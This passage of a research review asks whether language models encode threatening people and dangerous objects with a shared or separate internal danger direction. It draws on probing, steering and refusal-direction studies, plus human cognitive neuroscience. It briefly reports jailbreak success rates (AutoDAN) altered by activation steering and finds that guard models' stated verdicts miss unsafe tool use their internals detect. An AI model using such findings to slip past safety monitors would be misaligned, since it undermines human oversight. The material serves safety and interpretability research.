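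The researchers tested the emotion vectors on 12 messages that each suggest one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is trying to break into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The researchers took the activation at the last token before Claude's reply and calculated its cosine similarity with each vector. Each message generally matched the vector for its intended emotion, and messages about loss or threat raised the similarity with both the "sad" and "afraid" vectors.

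The evidence for object danger comes from the Tylenol message, in which a larger dose raised activation along the "terrified" direction. "Terrified" is a near-synonym of "afraid", and near-synonyms had very similar vectors. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but the difference in later layers was still pronounced at the last token before the reply. Vocabulary is less likely to explain this result than the break-in result, because the break-in message had no harmless version for comparison. A suitable one would describe a locksmith trying to get into the same apartment at the user's request while the same phone runs out of power.

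So a hostile stranger and a harmful quantity of painkillers both move Claude's activations towards fear. This is what a common danger signal would produce, but two movements can share a component along a third direction without being alike. Suppose that p is the change in activation due to the intruder, o is the change due to the overdose, and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the fear direction. Each is then 60 degrees from fear, and the angle between p and o can be anything from 0 to 120 degrees:

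−0.5 ≤ cos(p, o) ≤ 1

If p and o each have a cosine of 0.5 with the fear direction and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their cosine is guaranteed to be positive only if both are within 45 degrees of the fear direction, which requires cosines with it above 0.71. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't estimate p and o because they were studying emotions, not kinds of threat.

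Part of the response could also be to bad things in general rather than to danger. The main axis among the emotion vectors, which accounts for 26% of their variation, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Because fear is so near the negative end, almost any bad news might activate the fear vector.

Even a response specific to fear may not be a judgement about the intruder or the tablets. In another conversation, a user who was threatening nobody sent a jumble of technical phrases about "temporal coefficients" and "blue values". The "afraid" vector activated while Claude was considering whether the user might be confused or unwell, which Sofroniew and colleagues interpret as concern for the user's wellbeing. The apartment and Tylenol messages also describe a user who may come to harm, so a single signal for "the user is in trouble" would explain all three results. That signal would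 respond to both threatening people and dangerous objects, but only because it doesn't represent where the harm comes from.

Changing who is in danger would help show whether a vector tracks danger or concern for the user. The user could be the one breaking into a stranger's apartment, or could have slipped the tablets into someone else's drink. The danger remains in both cases, but the user is no longer the victim, so the vector's activation should stay high if it tracks danger and fall if it tracks concern for the user. Both rewritten messages describe a hostile person, however, so the tablet message also needs a version in which a stranger has taken too many by mistake.

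The 171 emotions also include "hostile", which allows another easy test, since that vector should activate for the message about a break-in but not for the one about an accidental overdose. If both messages raised "afraid" by similar amounts and only the break-in raised "hostile", the result would fit a shared danger signal with an additional component for threatening people.

### A fear direction in GPT-2

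A small amateur experiment looked for the same kind of direction in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The experimenter wrote 40 pairs of frightening and calm situations without emotional words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop or of a meadow, and took the difference of means. On ten held-out pairs, the frightening and calm situations didn't overlap along this direction in any of the 12 layers, and their averages were 1.50 to 1.86 standard deviations apart.

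If this result holds up, a model can have a fear direction without being large or trained as an assistant. But a separation of 1.50 to 1.86 normally corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.91, so the perfect result is probably due in part to the small number of test pairs. The separation was also present in the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words. This suggests that the separation comes from vocabulary, since "midnight" and "rooftop" are more ominous than "sunset" and "meadow" even out of context.

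The pairs mix the two kinds of threat. Being alone in a parking garage at midnight is frightening mostly because of who might be there, while a rooftop is dangerous because of the drop. Averaging over all the pairs always produces a single direction, and as the calculation for joint probes showed, that direction can separate threatening from safe cases of both kinds even if the kinds have perpendicular directions of their own. Splitting the pairs by kind and comparing the two directions would be a rough test of whether the model represents both kinds of threat in the same way.

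Steering gave no clear support for a shared danger signal. Adding a little of the direction to a prompt about reading a roommate's private messages moved the story towards a romantic betrayal. Adding more made the model repeat "I was so confused" and then "was so angry", and subtracting the direction produced broken text. The experimenter doubts that these effects reflect fear, because GPT-2 often repeats itself when something disturbs its activations. He also says the direction might represent arousal, or how noticeable a threat is, and that one model and one steering prompt are weak evidence.

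### Fifty-five kinds of harmful request

If a model has a general danger signal, its directions for many different harms should also be close together. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) report such a result for harmful requests. They trained a separate linear probe on the attention layers' output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 categories, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each was trained on ten harmful prompts from its category, with ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as safe examples. The probes' average accuracy on held-out data was 90%.

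The researchers then put the 55 weight vectors into one matrix and asked how many dimensions they occupy. A singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, the first direction's share is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

This share was at least 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. The set of vectors is low-rank, meaning that it nearly fits into a few dimensions, in this case one.

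To see how strong that result is, suppose that all 55 vectors have the same length and every pair has the same cosine c. The first direction's share is then (1 + 54c) / 55. Perpendicular vectors would give 1/55, or about 2%. A 95% share requires a cosine of about 0.95, which would put the probes for racial hate and employment scams only about 18 degrees apart.

Low rank shows that the probes have much in common, but not that what they share is harmfulness. All 55 had to separate harmful questions from the same ten Alpaca prompts, so each could use any difference between the two sets, such as topic, phrasing or length. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a part common to all the probes, with squared length A, and an unrelated part of its own, with squared length B. Then the cosine between two probes' weight vectors is c = A / (A + B), and a cosine of 0.95 requires A to be 19 times B.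 The decomposition would look the same whether the common part represented harmfulness or some other difference between the two sets.

The probes are certainly similar, but the words they rank highest suggest that much of what they share isn't harmfulness. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on text from another dataset and listed the top ten words for several categories and layers. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". A danger signal should not respond so strongly to a word like "Halifax". Only the tenth word in each list fits its category, "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft.

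The probes also generalised poorly. Their combined accuracy on harmful requests from HarmBench and safe questions from a set of school mathematics problems averaged 65% across layers, compared with 50% for guessing. In the first and last layers, they tended to label the harmful requests as safe. The experiment on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, another open model, gave a similar but weaker low-rank pattern, and its probes missed even more of the HarmBench requests.

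The categories also share more than one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, the new ones were still accurate. The new probes were also similar to one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. If this second shared direction also reflects the difference between the two collections of text, it is unsurprising, because collections usually differ in several ways at once.

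Shah and colleagues' best evidence that the first direction affects the model's behavior comes from steering with it. Subtracting the direction raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting around safety training, from 94% to 50%. Removing the direction by ablation had almost no effect, with 91% safe responses.

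Subtracting the direction made Llama-3.1 safer, which is odd for a danger signal. Adding the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues made Llama3 refuse harmless requests, so subtracting a danger signal should make a model less cautious. The mismatch suggests that the Llama-3.1 direction has more to do with producing harmful text than with recognising harm.

Later work on refusal also gives less support to a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds a distinct direction for each of its 11 categories. Those categories, like the 55, concern what a user asks for. A request for help with a scam is closer to person threat than to object danger because it involves someone who may want to do harm, while a question about a frayed cable would normally count as safe. Even a direction shared by all harmful requests could therefore leave out object danger entirely.

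The study could be extended to accidental hazards, such as hot oil, loose bolts and gas leaks. Each category would need its own safe prompts with matching wording. The experimenter would find the first direction from the harmful requests alone, then measure how much of each hazard probe lies along it. If that fraction stayed far above the fraction for an unrelated probe, such as one for past versus present tense, malicious requests and accidental hazards would share a direction that the choice of safe prompts could not explain.

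## Results that point to separate danger signals

The evidence for separate danger signals is also indirect, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of how a language model represents hostile people and how it represents dangerous objects. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no such experiment, and a second search found no studies comparing a user's malicious intent with a hazardous topic. Neither search covered journals, forums or company reports, so a direct test may exist elsewhere.

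An experiment on intent and topic would closely resemble the threat question and be fairly easy to build. Some prompts would have a hazardous topic but no bad intent, such as asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and others would have a harmless topic but bad intent, such as a man asking when Anna's bus arrives so that he can attack her at the stop. With prompts for all four combinations, an experimenter could estimate one direction for intent and one for topic, then compare them.

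In the closest published result, Tsatsos's probes often flagged harmless requests that sounded harmful. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than predictions from the words alone, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. The probes therefore respond partly to topic or wording. Without testing requests like the one about the bus, it is hard to say whether they also respond to intent.

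Zhao and colleagues compared the harmfulness directions for different risk categories of harmful requests and found that they differed in every model tested, with larger differences in newer models such as Llama3 and Qwen2. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' 55 probes were nearly parallel. The categories in both studies concern what a user asks for, so neither result shows how a model would represent the danger of an object.

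### Stated harm and physical hazards

The closest comparison to people and objects is between instructions that state a harm and instructions that would cause one by accident. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* used 600 instructions for a simulated household robot from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Half were safe. The unsafe half contained 113 textual risks, in which the wording expresses the harm (such as "ignite the curtain"), and 187 physical risks, in which the wording is harmless but the action is dangerous (such as putting a metal fork in the microwave). Someone who wants a curtain set on fire probably means harm, while someone who wants a fork microwaved may not know it is dangerous. The division therefore somewhat resembles the one between threatening people and dangerous objects, although the instructions describe household tasks rather than hostile people.

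The researchers trained one probe for each type of risk and also calculated differences of means. The table shows their angles as cosines, along with the share of each type that the other type's probe detected.

| Model | Cosine, probes | Cosine, differences of means | Textual probe on physical risks | Physical probe on textual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.65 | 19.8% | 68.1% |
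| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.27 | 0.58 | 31.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.45 | 32.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.31 | 0.38 | 31.6% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.22 | 0.84 | 38.0% | 67.3% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 0.32 | 0.52 | 25.7% | 71.7% |

The probe angles for the four Qwen2.5 models lie between 72 and 76 degrees. For the smallest model, the random-split test gave 76.3 degrees (cosine 0.24) for the real division and an average of 60.4 degrees (cosine 0.49) for random ones. If textual and physical risks formed a single class, the real division should have given a cosine near 0.49. It gave about half that, so the two types differ, but the cosine is still well above 0, which suggests some overlap. The researchers didn't complete the random-split test for the larger models, so it is unclear how much of those angles is noise.

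Part of the overlap comes from using the same safe tasks for both probes. If groups of 113 and 187 dangerous examples are each compared with the same 300 safe ones, and all are equally noisy, the two differences of means would have an expected cosine of about 0.32 even if the model had no danger signal. This calculation doesn't apply exactly to probe weights, but it suggests that the probes' cosine of 0.24 is only weak evidence of a shared danger signal.

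Other results from the study are better evidence of overlap. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the physical probe detected a larger share of the textual risks (85.0%) than of the physical ones (80.8%). In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a threshold along the textual difference of means misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks, and one along the physical difference of means misclassified 159. A boundary that combined the two directions misclassified 148. This small improvement would be surprising if each direction represented only its own type of risk. But a probe on the full activation misclassified only about 83 tasks, so the two directions together miss much of what separates safe tasks from unsafe ones.

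The textual probe transferred poorly to the physical tasks, but word cues could explain this. The researchers classed an unsafe task as textual if it contained any of their 25 keywords, such as "break", which appears in 34 textual tasks and only one safe task. A textual probe can do well by detecting these words, but that won't help it on the physical tasks, which by definition contain none of them. The physical probe had to rely on something else, which also worked on most of the textual tasks. Transfer could therefore be this uneven even if the model had a single danger signal.

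A word-count classifier detected 94.7% of the textual risks, while a probe trained on both types of risk, using activations from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 93.8%. For physical risks, the classifier detected 70.1% and the probe 81.3%. The activations therefore added little to word counts for textual risks but a useful amount for physical ones. A stricter test than random splits would divide the unsafe tasks using an unrelated list of keywords, such as names of furniture, and check whether that also raises the angle well above 60 degrees. PJB-2K, the set with balanced vocabulary, can't be used to measure the angle again because it contains only physical risks.

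The measured similarity also depends on the estimator. In Phi-3.5-mini, the two differences of means have a cosine of 0.84, the highest in the table, while the two probes have a cosine of 0.22, the lowest. The high cosine indicates that both types of risk move the model's activations in much the same direction on average, though the shared safe tasks make the directions look more similar than they are.

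An angle above 70 degrees can also separate two estimates of a single property. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports two harm directions that are 73 degrees apart, although both came from the same prompts, labels and layer. One was computed from the largest value of each activation entry across a request's tokens, and the other from the activation at the last token. The robot study used the last token for both types of risk, so this difference in method can't explain the angle between them. But an angle of 72 to 76 degrees still isn't evidence of two concepts until a baseline, such as the random splits, shows what angle one concept would produce.

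### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Guard models read conversations and label them safe or unsafe. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether guard models, and the general-purpose models they were built from, represent two kinds of harm by AI agents in the same way. The first, harmful content, is openly harmful text, such as instructions for turning a commercial drone into a weapon. The second, unsafe tool use, is an action that looks ordinary but doesn't fit the tool or the agent's instructions or authority.

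The examples of harmful content were 258 pairs of simulated conversations from a collection called HAICOSYSTEM. Both conversations in a pair had the same scenario and tools, but the agent produced something harmful in only one. The examples of unsafe tool use were 180 pairs from a benchmark called TraceSafe. Within each pair, every message and the final action were identical, and only the tool's description differed. In one pair, an agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe version of the tool has inputs named "username" and "password", while the unsafe version has inputs named "u" and "p", with no explanation of which one takes the password.

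Jiao and Anderson estimated a direction from each set of pairs by taking a difference of means. In a general-purpose Qwen model, the tool-use direction ranked the unsafe version above the safe one in 98% of held-out pairs. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the figure fell to 54%, near chance. The content direction ranked 73% of its own held-out pairs correctly.

The cosine between the two directions stayed near zero through most layers of the Qwen model and of a Llama model. Noise is unlikely to be the reason, because directions for the same harm, estimated from separate halves of the pairs, had cosines as high as 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. If both harms had a split-half cosine of 0.81, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a full-sample reliability of 0.90, so noise would reduce a true cosine by only about a tenth. The reduction could be larger at other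 layers, because 0.81 and 0.87 are the highest values in each model.

In all three guard models, the directions for content and tool use also ranked each other's pairs less accurately, on average, than their own. The researchers averaged transfer from content to tool use with transfer from tool use to content, so an asymmetry like the one in the robot study wouldn't show.

The low cosine may arise because one set of pairs varies what the agent writes, while the other varies a tool's documentation. The tool-use direction could therefore represent confusing documentation instead of danger. Editing an unused tool's documentation rules out a response to bad documentation anywhere in the conversation, but not a response to bad documentation of the tool in use. To test this, an experimenter could abbreviate the inputs of a harmless tool, such as one that reports the weather.

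### The check within a single dataset

Jiao and Anderson addressed the difference in sources by using ATBench, a benchmark that has both kinds of harm in one format. They compared 250 records of unsafe tool use and 69 of harmful content with the same 503 harmless records. They removed the direction that separated all the unsafe records from the harmless ones, then fitted a new direction for each kind of harm. On held-out records, these directions had AUROCs of 0.75–0.78 on the kind of harm they were fitted to and 0.30–0.37 on the other.

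The scores below 0.5 are probably the artefact that arises when an experimenter removes the common directions from only two kinds of harm. Let t and c be what remains of the average differences for tool use and content. If the researchers removed a difference of means, as in their main analysis, and the training half kept the same proportions, then

250t + 69c = 0

so the two remainders point in exactly opposite directions.

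The researchers removed the common direction so that a probe couldn't transfer just by learning a general difference between unsafe and harmless records. But for the threat question, that general difference is the shared signal an experimenter would look for, so measuring transfer before the removal would be more useful. The scores of 0.75–0.78 still show that the two kinds differ in some way beyond their shared harmfulness, though the difference could be one of topic. If they were random samples from one class, almost nothing but noise would remain after the removal, and each probe would score about 0.5 on its own kind.

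### One probe for both kinds of harm

The study also shows how a joint probe can succeed without a common direction. Jiao and Anderson trained one probe on six benchmarks, using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They calculated how much each of the 2,560 entries in the activation contributed to the probe's score. Half of the score difference for tool use came from 23 entries, which accounted for 11% of the difference for harmful content. Half of the difference for harmful content came from 16 entries, which accounted for 1% of the difference for tool use. The probe apparently added two largely separate signals together.

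That probe had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 80.7 on new records from the six benchmarks. When the researchers trained the probe on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark in turn, the average fell to 62.6. The score on TraceSafe fell from 77.5 to 41.7, which is worse than guessing. Either the benchmarks share little danger signal or the probe learned features specific to each one.

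The guard models' own verdicts ranked more than 70% of the content pairs correctly but did no better than chance on the tool-use pairs, even though the activations inside the same models separated those pairs well. An experiment that relied only on a model's stated verdicts could therefore miss a danger that the model represents internally.

### Threats to safety and threats to values

The experiment that comes closest to studying threatening people doesn't include dangerous objects. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of threat from a rival group: realistic threats to physical safety or resources, and symbolic threats to values or traditions. In one realistic scene, members of another group surround a bus and force the passengers off. In one symbolic scene, activists petition to ban the threatened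 group's morning chant. The matching harmless scenes include an escort service for people travelling at night and a banner praising that group's meditation.

The researchers used Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. They estimated each threat vector as the difference of means between 120 threatening and 120 harmless scenes, then scored 300 new scenes of each type. The effect sizes below are differences between average scores, measured in standard deviations. The AUROCs follow from these effect sizes if the scores are normally distributed.

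| Comparison | Vector used | Effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat and its harmless scenes | Realistic threat | 2.90 | 0.98 |
| Symbolic threat and its harmless scenes | Symbolic threat | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Symbolic threat and realistic threat | Symbolic minus realistic | 3.95 | 0.997 |

Abdurahman and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the model has two distinct threat states. But the vector in that row also contains the difference in topic:

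mean(symbolic threats) − mean(realistic threats) = [mean(symbolic harmless) − mean(realistic harmless)] + [d(symbolic) − d(realistic)]

The first bracket is the difference between harmless scenes about customs and harmless scenes about transport or safety. It could produce a large effect even if the two threat directions were identical. If the harmless scenes were as far apart along the vector as the threatening ones, that would show this problem, but the researchers don't report the harmless scenes' scores. The supplement also doesn't give the cosine between the realistic and symbolic threat vectors.

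A second set of texts gives a rough idea of how much topic matters. The researchers wrote statements of belief for simulated characters, each mentioning both safety and values. A realistic-threat statement says that a rival group threatens the character's safety but not the character's values, and a symbolic-threat statement says the reverse. The effect size for symbolic against realistic threat was only 0.96 on these statements (an AUROC of about 0.75), compared with 3.95 on the scenes. Some of the drop may come from applying the vector to a different style of text, but much of the original separation was probably due to topic. The remaining 0.96 is better evidence of a difference in threat type, though it may be partly due to word order. The example statements put safety first and values last, and the activations come from the last token.

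The same statements also give weak evidence of some overlap. Along the realistic-threat vector, the average score was −0.64 with no threat, 0.62 with a realistic threat and 0.92 with both a realistic and a symbolic threat. Adding the symbolic threat raised the score by 0.30, about a quarter as much as the realistic threat had. Along the symbolic-threat vector, the symbolic threat raised the score by 1.28, and adding a realistic threat raised it by another 0.29. If the two vectors were perpendicular, the increases from adding the second threat would be near zero, other things being equal. But adding a threat also removes a denial ("You do not feel…"), which might raise the score by itself.

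The supplement lists an average score of 0.93 on the realistic-threat vector for unrelated scenes, such as a man looking at a bus timetable. This is higher than the 0.62 for statements of realistic threat. The main text describes the scores of such controls as close to zero or negative, so the 0.93 may be missing a minus sign and needs checking.

### Steering with the two threat vectors

Steering did not separate the two kinds of threat. The researchers estimated new vectors from the belief statements and added them while the model responded to minor encounters, such as a member of another group bumping into someone and apologising. GPT-4o rated the hostility of each response from 1 to 5.

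| Vector added | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Hostility | 1.63 | 4.44 |

Both threat vectors raised hostility slightly and by similar amounts, which could happen with either one shared signal or two separate ones. Showing a double dissociation would require measuring at least two outcomes, such as how unsafe and how disrespected the character feels. The results also include no random or valence vector for comparison, so general negativity or the disturbance caused by steering may explain part of the increase. With much stronger steering along the realistic-threat vector, the text became repetitive and incoherent.

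Realistic and symbolic threat affected behaviour differently in a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by the same model. Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat (regression coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Symbolic threat worked almost entirely by making characters favour their own group, while realistic threat also had a direct effect. These differences came from statements in the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that separate directions inside the model caused them.

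All of these threats come from hostile people, so the study can't show a division between people and objects. It could provide a baseline for how much threats from people differ from each other, as kitchen and road hazards do for objects. If threats to safety and threats to values already have clearly different directions, an equally large difference between people and objects would not be special.

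### A refusal direction that follows sentence form

One forum post argues that a refusal direction doesn't track danger at all. The author derived the direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" in nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, then tested it on 20 sets of four sentences. Each sentence was either a request or a statement, and its content was either harmful or neutral, such as a bomb or a candle. Sentence form accounted for 64% of the variation in scores left after setting aside the other effects, compared with 8% for content. The neutral version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the comparisons.

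The result deserves little weight until someone repeats it with more sentences. The phrases are about whether an assistant agrees to help, so there was little reason to expect them to measure danger. Zhao and colleagues had already found that refusal and harmfulness have different directions. A second direction, derived from the differences between harmful and neutral requests, also mostly followed sentence form. But this direction was the main axis of variation among those differences, not their average. If the calculation subtracted the average first, as standard software does, it removed what the harmful requests had in common.

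### How close each study comes to people and objects

| Study | What it compared | Distance from people and objects |
|---|---|---|
| *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* | Instructions that state a harm and instructions that cause one physically | Closest. The physical risks are object dangers, but the stated harms involve no hostile person |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Threats to safety or resources and threats to values | Halfway. The people are hostile, but they are the source of both kinds of threat |
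| Jiao and Anderson | Harmful content and unsafe tool use | Far. Some of the content serves bad intentions, but a badly documented tool is not a physical hazard |
| Zhao and colleagues | Categories of harmful request | Far. Every category concerns what a user asks for |
| Tsatsos | Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful | Far. The test concerns wording more than the source of danger |
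| Forum post on refusal | Harmful and neutral content, in requests and statements | Farthest. The direction concerns agreeing or declining to help |

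## What sharing or separation would say about modular judgement

Whether a model has one danger signal or two is relevant to an older debate about how minds judge risk. On the modular account, one specialised mechanism recognises hostile agents and another recognises physical hazards. On the general account, a single process estimates how much harm to expect, whatever the source. *Reason and less* (2014) describes an extreme modular account, in which the mind consists of thousands of special-purpose modules, each favoured by natural selection because it solved a problem our ancestors faced.

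### The case for each account

The best argument for modules is that the two kinds of threat require different information. Judging Paul requires information such as what he wants and believes, while judging the oil depends on things like how hot it is and what is near it. A mechanism that detects aims would not help with the oil and might wrongly attribute spite to it. Using a mechanism built for hot oil to judge Paul would work even less well, because he can wait until Anna has stopped watching.

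The general account is strongest where someone has to choose between dangers. Suppose Anna can leave a building through a hallway, where a man may attack her, or down an icy fire escape. To compare the two routes she needs a single scale:

expected harm = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × severity)

Suppose a woman must choose between risking an attack and risking a fall from a fire escape. If the attack has a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 50, and the fall has a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 10, the expected harms are 5 and 3, so the fire escape is the better choice. She could not work this out from two modules that each output only "danger". A general process can also handle threats that fit neither module well, such as a drunk driver.

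These arguments apply to different stages of a judgement, so both could be right. Separate mechanisms might predict what Paul and the ice will do, and a later step might put both predictions on one scale.

Varying intention gives a sharper contrast. Suppose a roof tile is falling towards Anna, and Paul either knocked it loose by accident or threw it at her. A model that only estimates harm over the next two seconds should rate both scenes the same, because the tile will do the same damage, whereas a mechanism for hostile agents should respond only to the throw. The question has to specify the next two seconds because, if Paul threw the tile, he may throw another.

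### Cheats and precautions

Experiments on people can suggest what to look for in a language model, but they are not evidence about models. A model has no amygdala and did not evolve, and it may give humanlike answers only because people wrote the text it learned from.

Much of the human research uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle about finding violations of a rule. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes a version with four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, so the right answer is to turn over those two, but typically only about 10% of people choose them.

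People do much better with two kinds of everyday rule, social contracts and precautions. In a social contract, someone who takes a benefit owes something in return, such as filling the tank after borrowing a car. A precaution is a rule such as wearing a surgical mask when working with tuberculosis patients. For both kinds, 65–80% of people pick the right cards. Many psychologists therefore thought that one mechanism handled both, perhaps along with every other rule about what people may or must do.

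In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient* (2002), Stone, Cosmides and colleagues tested this with a man, R.M. A bicycle accident at 25 had damaged his orbitofrontal cortex (behind the eyes) and the front of his temporal lobes, and cut off both amygdalae from their main input. They gave him 18 social contracts and 23 precautions, which averaged almost the same length (153.7 and 154.0 words) and were equally hard for 37 people without brain damage. They also tested two patients with large injuries to some of the same areas.

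| Correct answers | Precautions | Social contracts |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| R.B., more tissue lost than R.M. | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| B.G., orbitofrontal cortex intact | 100% | 100% |
| People without brain damage | 71.0% | 69.8% |

R.M. did as well as other people on precautions and far worse on social contracts. The gap between his two scores was 31 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2 points in the comparison group, which put him 2.6 standard deviations above that average. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the problems he got wrong were not the ones other people found hardest. His family also said he didn't notice when someone was taking advantage of him.

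This is strong evidence for one patient, but it rests on few problems. R.M. solved 7 of the 18 social contract problems, and comparing his two scores directly gives a z of 1.96, right at the usual threshold for significance. The result is also a single dissociation, and Stone and colleagues say a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the case considerably. They suggest looking for one among people with damage to the medial frontal cortex, who may feel too little anxiety.

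R.M.'s deficit may also extend beyond detecting cheats. He scored 80% on a test of recognising when someone has unintentionally said something awkward, while the other two patients scored 100%. He may have had trouble working out what the people in the stories wanted, which is necessary for understanding a social contract. Researchers could make a similar mistake with a model if they damaged its general ability to infer motives and concluded that it had a separate signal for hostile people.

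Cheating also differs from hostility, because someone can cheat without being dangerous, as when they return a car with an empty tank, and can attack a stranger without breaking any agreement. R.M.'s case suggests a narrower but useful hypothesis, which is that someone can lose the ability to judge what people are up to but still be able to judge hazards.

The falling tile is meant to test whether intention matters, and follow-up work suggests that it does for social contracts. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) found that people look for violations of a social contract only when the search is likely to expose someone who intends to cheat. They don't look when the violation would be an accident, when it wouldn't benefit the violator or when the situation makes cheating difficult. Violating a precaution can be dangerous even by accident, as when a nurse forgets her mask. People are good at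 spotting these violations whether or not they are deliberate, according to earlier research discussed in *Theory of mind broad and narrow* (Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, 2006).

Ermer and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. They analysed 12 of 20 volunteers, excluding four for poor performance and four for technical or anatomical reasons. Participants were almost equally accurate on social contracts (90.6%) and precautions (91.7%), and took almost the same time to respond (1,883 and 1,880 milliseconds). But while they read the stories, social contracts produced more activity in parts of the temporal lobes that other studies link to thinking about mental states. Precautions produced more activity in other areas, mainly the frontal lobe and cingulate cortex.

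The evidence for the differences during reading is weak. The four areas that responded more to social contracts contained 11 to 16 voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain), the minimum for counting an area was 10, and the researchers did not correct their threshold for the number of places they tested. They also report that responses to individual stories of the two kinds hardly overlapped in these areas. This shows that one or two unusual stories didn't cause the difference, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because the researchers had chosen the areas for showing that difference. While participants judged the cards, no area responded more to social contracts, although 15 responded more to precautions.

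*Reason and less* uses the legal drinking age as its example of a social contract. Ermer and colleagues avoided such rules because a drinker sees the age limit as a condition for getting a benefit, while the people who made the rule see it as a precaution. A test sentence about a threat can be just as ambiguous, depending on whose perspective the reader takes.

### Objections from critics

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, argue that the card task can't reveal specialised reasoning. In their view, people choose whichever cards the story makes relevant, and they do so as part of understanding the text, before any other kind of inference can operate. Buller (2005), in *Evolutionary psychology*, calls the evidence for a cheater-detection module and for several similar claims inconclusive at best.

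R.M.'s results answer part of this criticism, because the two sets of rules had the same logical form and both concerned what people must do. But if understanding the story determines which cards people choose, R.M. may have failed to understand the story. The objection applies equally to language models, which is another reason to test them on plain sentences first.

Ermer and Kiehl (2010), in *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning*, found a deficit in both kinds of reasoning. Psychopathic prisoners did worse than matched non-psychopathic prisoners on social contracts and precautions, but not on rules that merely describe people, such as that someone from North Dakota likes the cold. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The logic of a psychopath*, the sample was 67 prisoners, and the non-psychopaths reasoned much like college students.

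A single process that weighs consequences would explain this result, because damage to it should impair both kinds of judgement but not plain description. But psychopathy might equally affect two separate modules. Losing both abilities is therefore weaker evidence for one mechanism than losing only one of them is for two. The same is true when an experimenter disables parts of a model.

### How the brain responds to social and non-social threats

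Brain imaging supports both accounts, depending on what the researchers measured. Studies that compare a region's response to threats with its response to neutral material tend to find activity common to different kinds of threat. *Neural mechanisms of affective matching across faces and scenes* (2019) reports more activity in both amygdalae for negative scenes than for neutral ones, whether or not the scenes were social. Negative faces did not have this effect. *Evolutionary and Modern Image Content Differentially Influence the Processing of Emotional Pictures* (2017) also found that both amygdalae responded more to threatening pictures than to neutral ones, with ancient and modern dangers combined.

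A response in the same brain region is weak evidence of a common code because each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, some of which may respond to people and others to things. Valence or arousal could also explain the activity, since negative pictures are unpleasant and agitating.

*The amygdala's response to face and emotional information* (2014) describes a better design, with pictures of fearful and neutral faces and threatening and neutral objects. If the amygdala responds to threat in general, the difference in its response between neutral and threatening pictures should be the same for faces and objects. If it responds mainly to social threats, the difference should be larger for faces. Earlier studies had supported both predictions. The four groups of pictures correspond closely to the four groups of test sentences, though a fearful face shows someone who is afraid, not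 someone threatening.

Studies that look for finer patterns tend to find separation. In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) showed 21 people 20-second videos of spiders, heights and social encounters, and asked them to rate their fear after each one. The researchers then looked for local patterns of brain activity that predicted the ratings, and applied the transfer test by checking whether a pattern from one situation also worked in another. In the great majority of regions that carried information about fear, the pattern depended on the situation. *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about sweating and heart activity, using videos of the same three situations.

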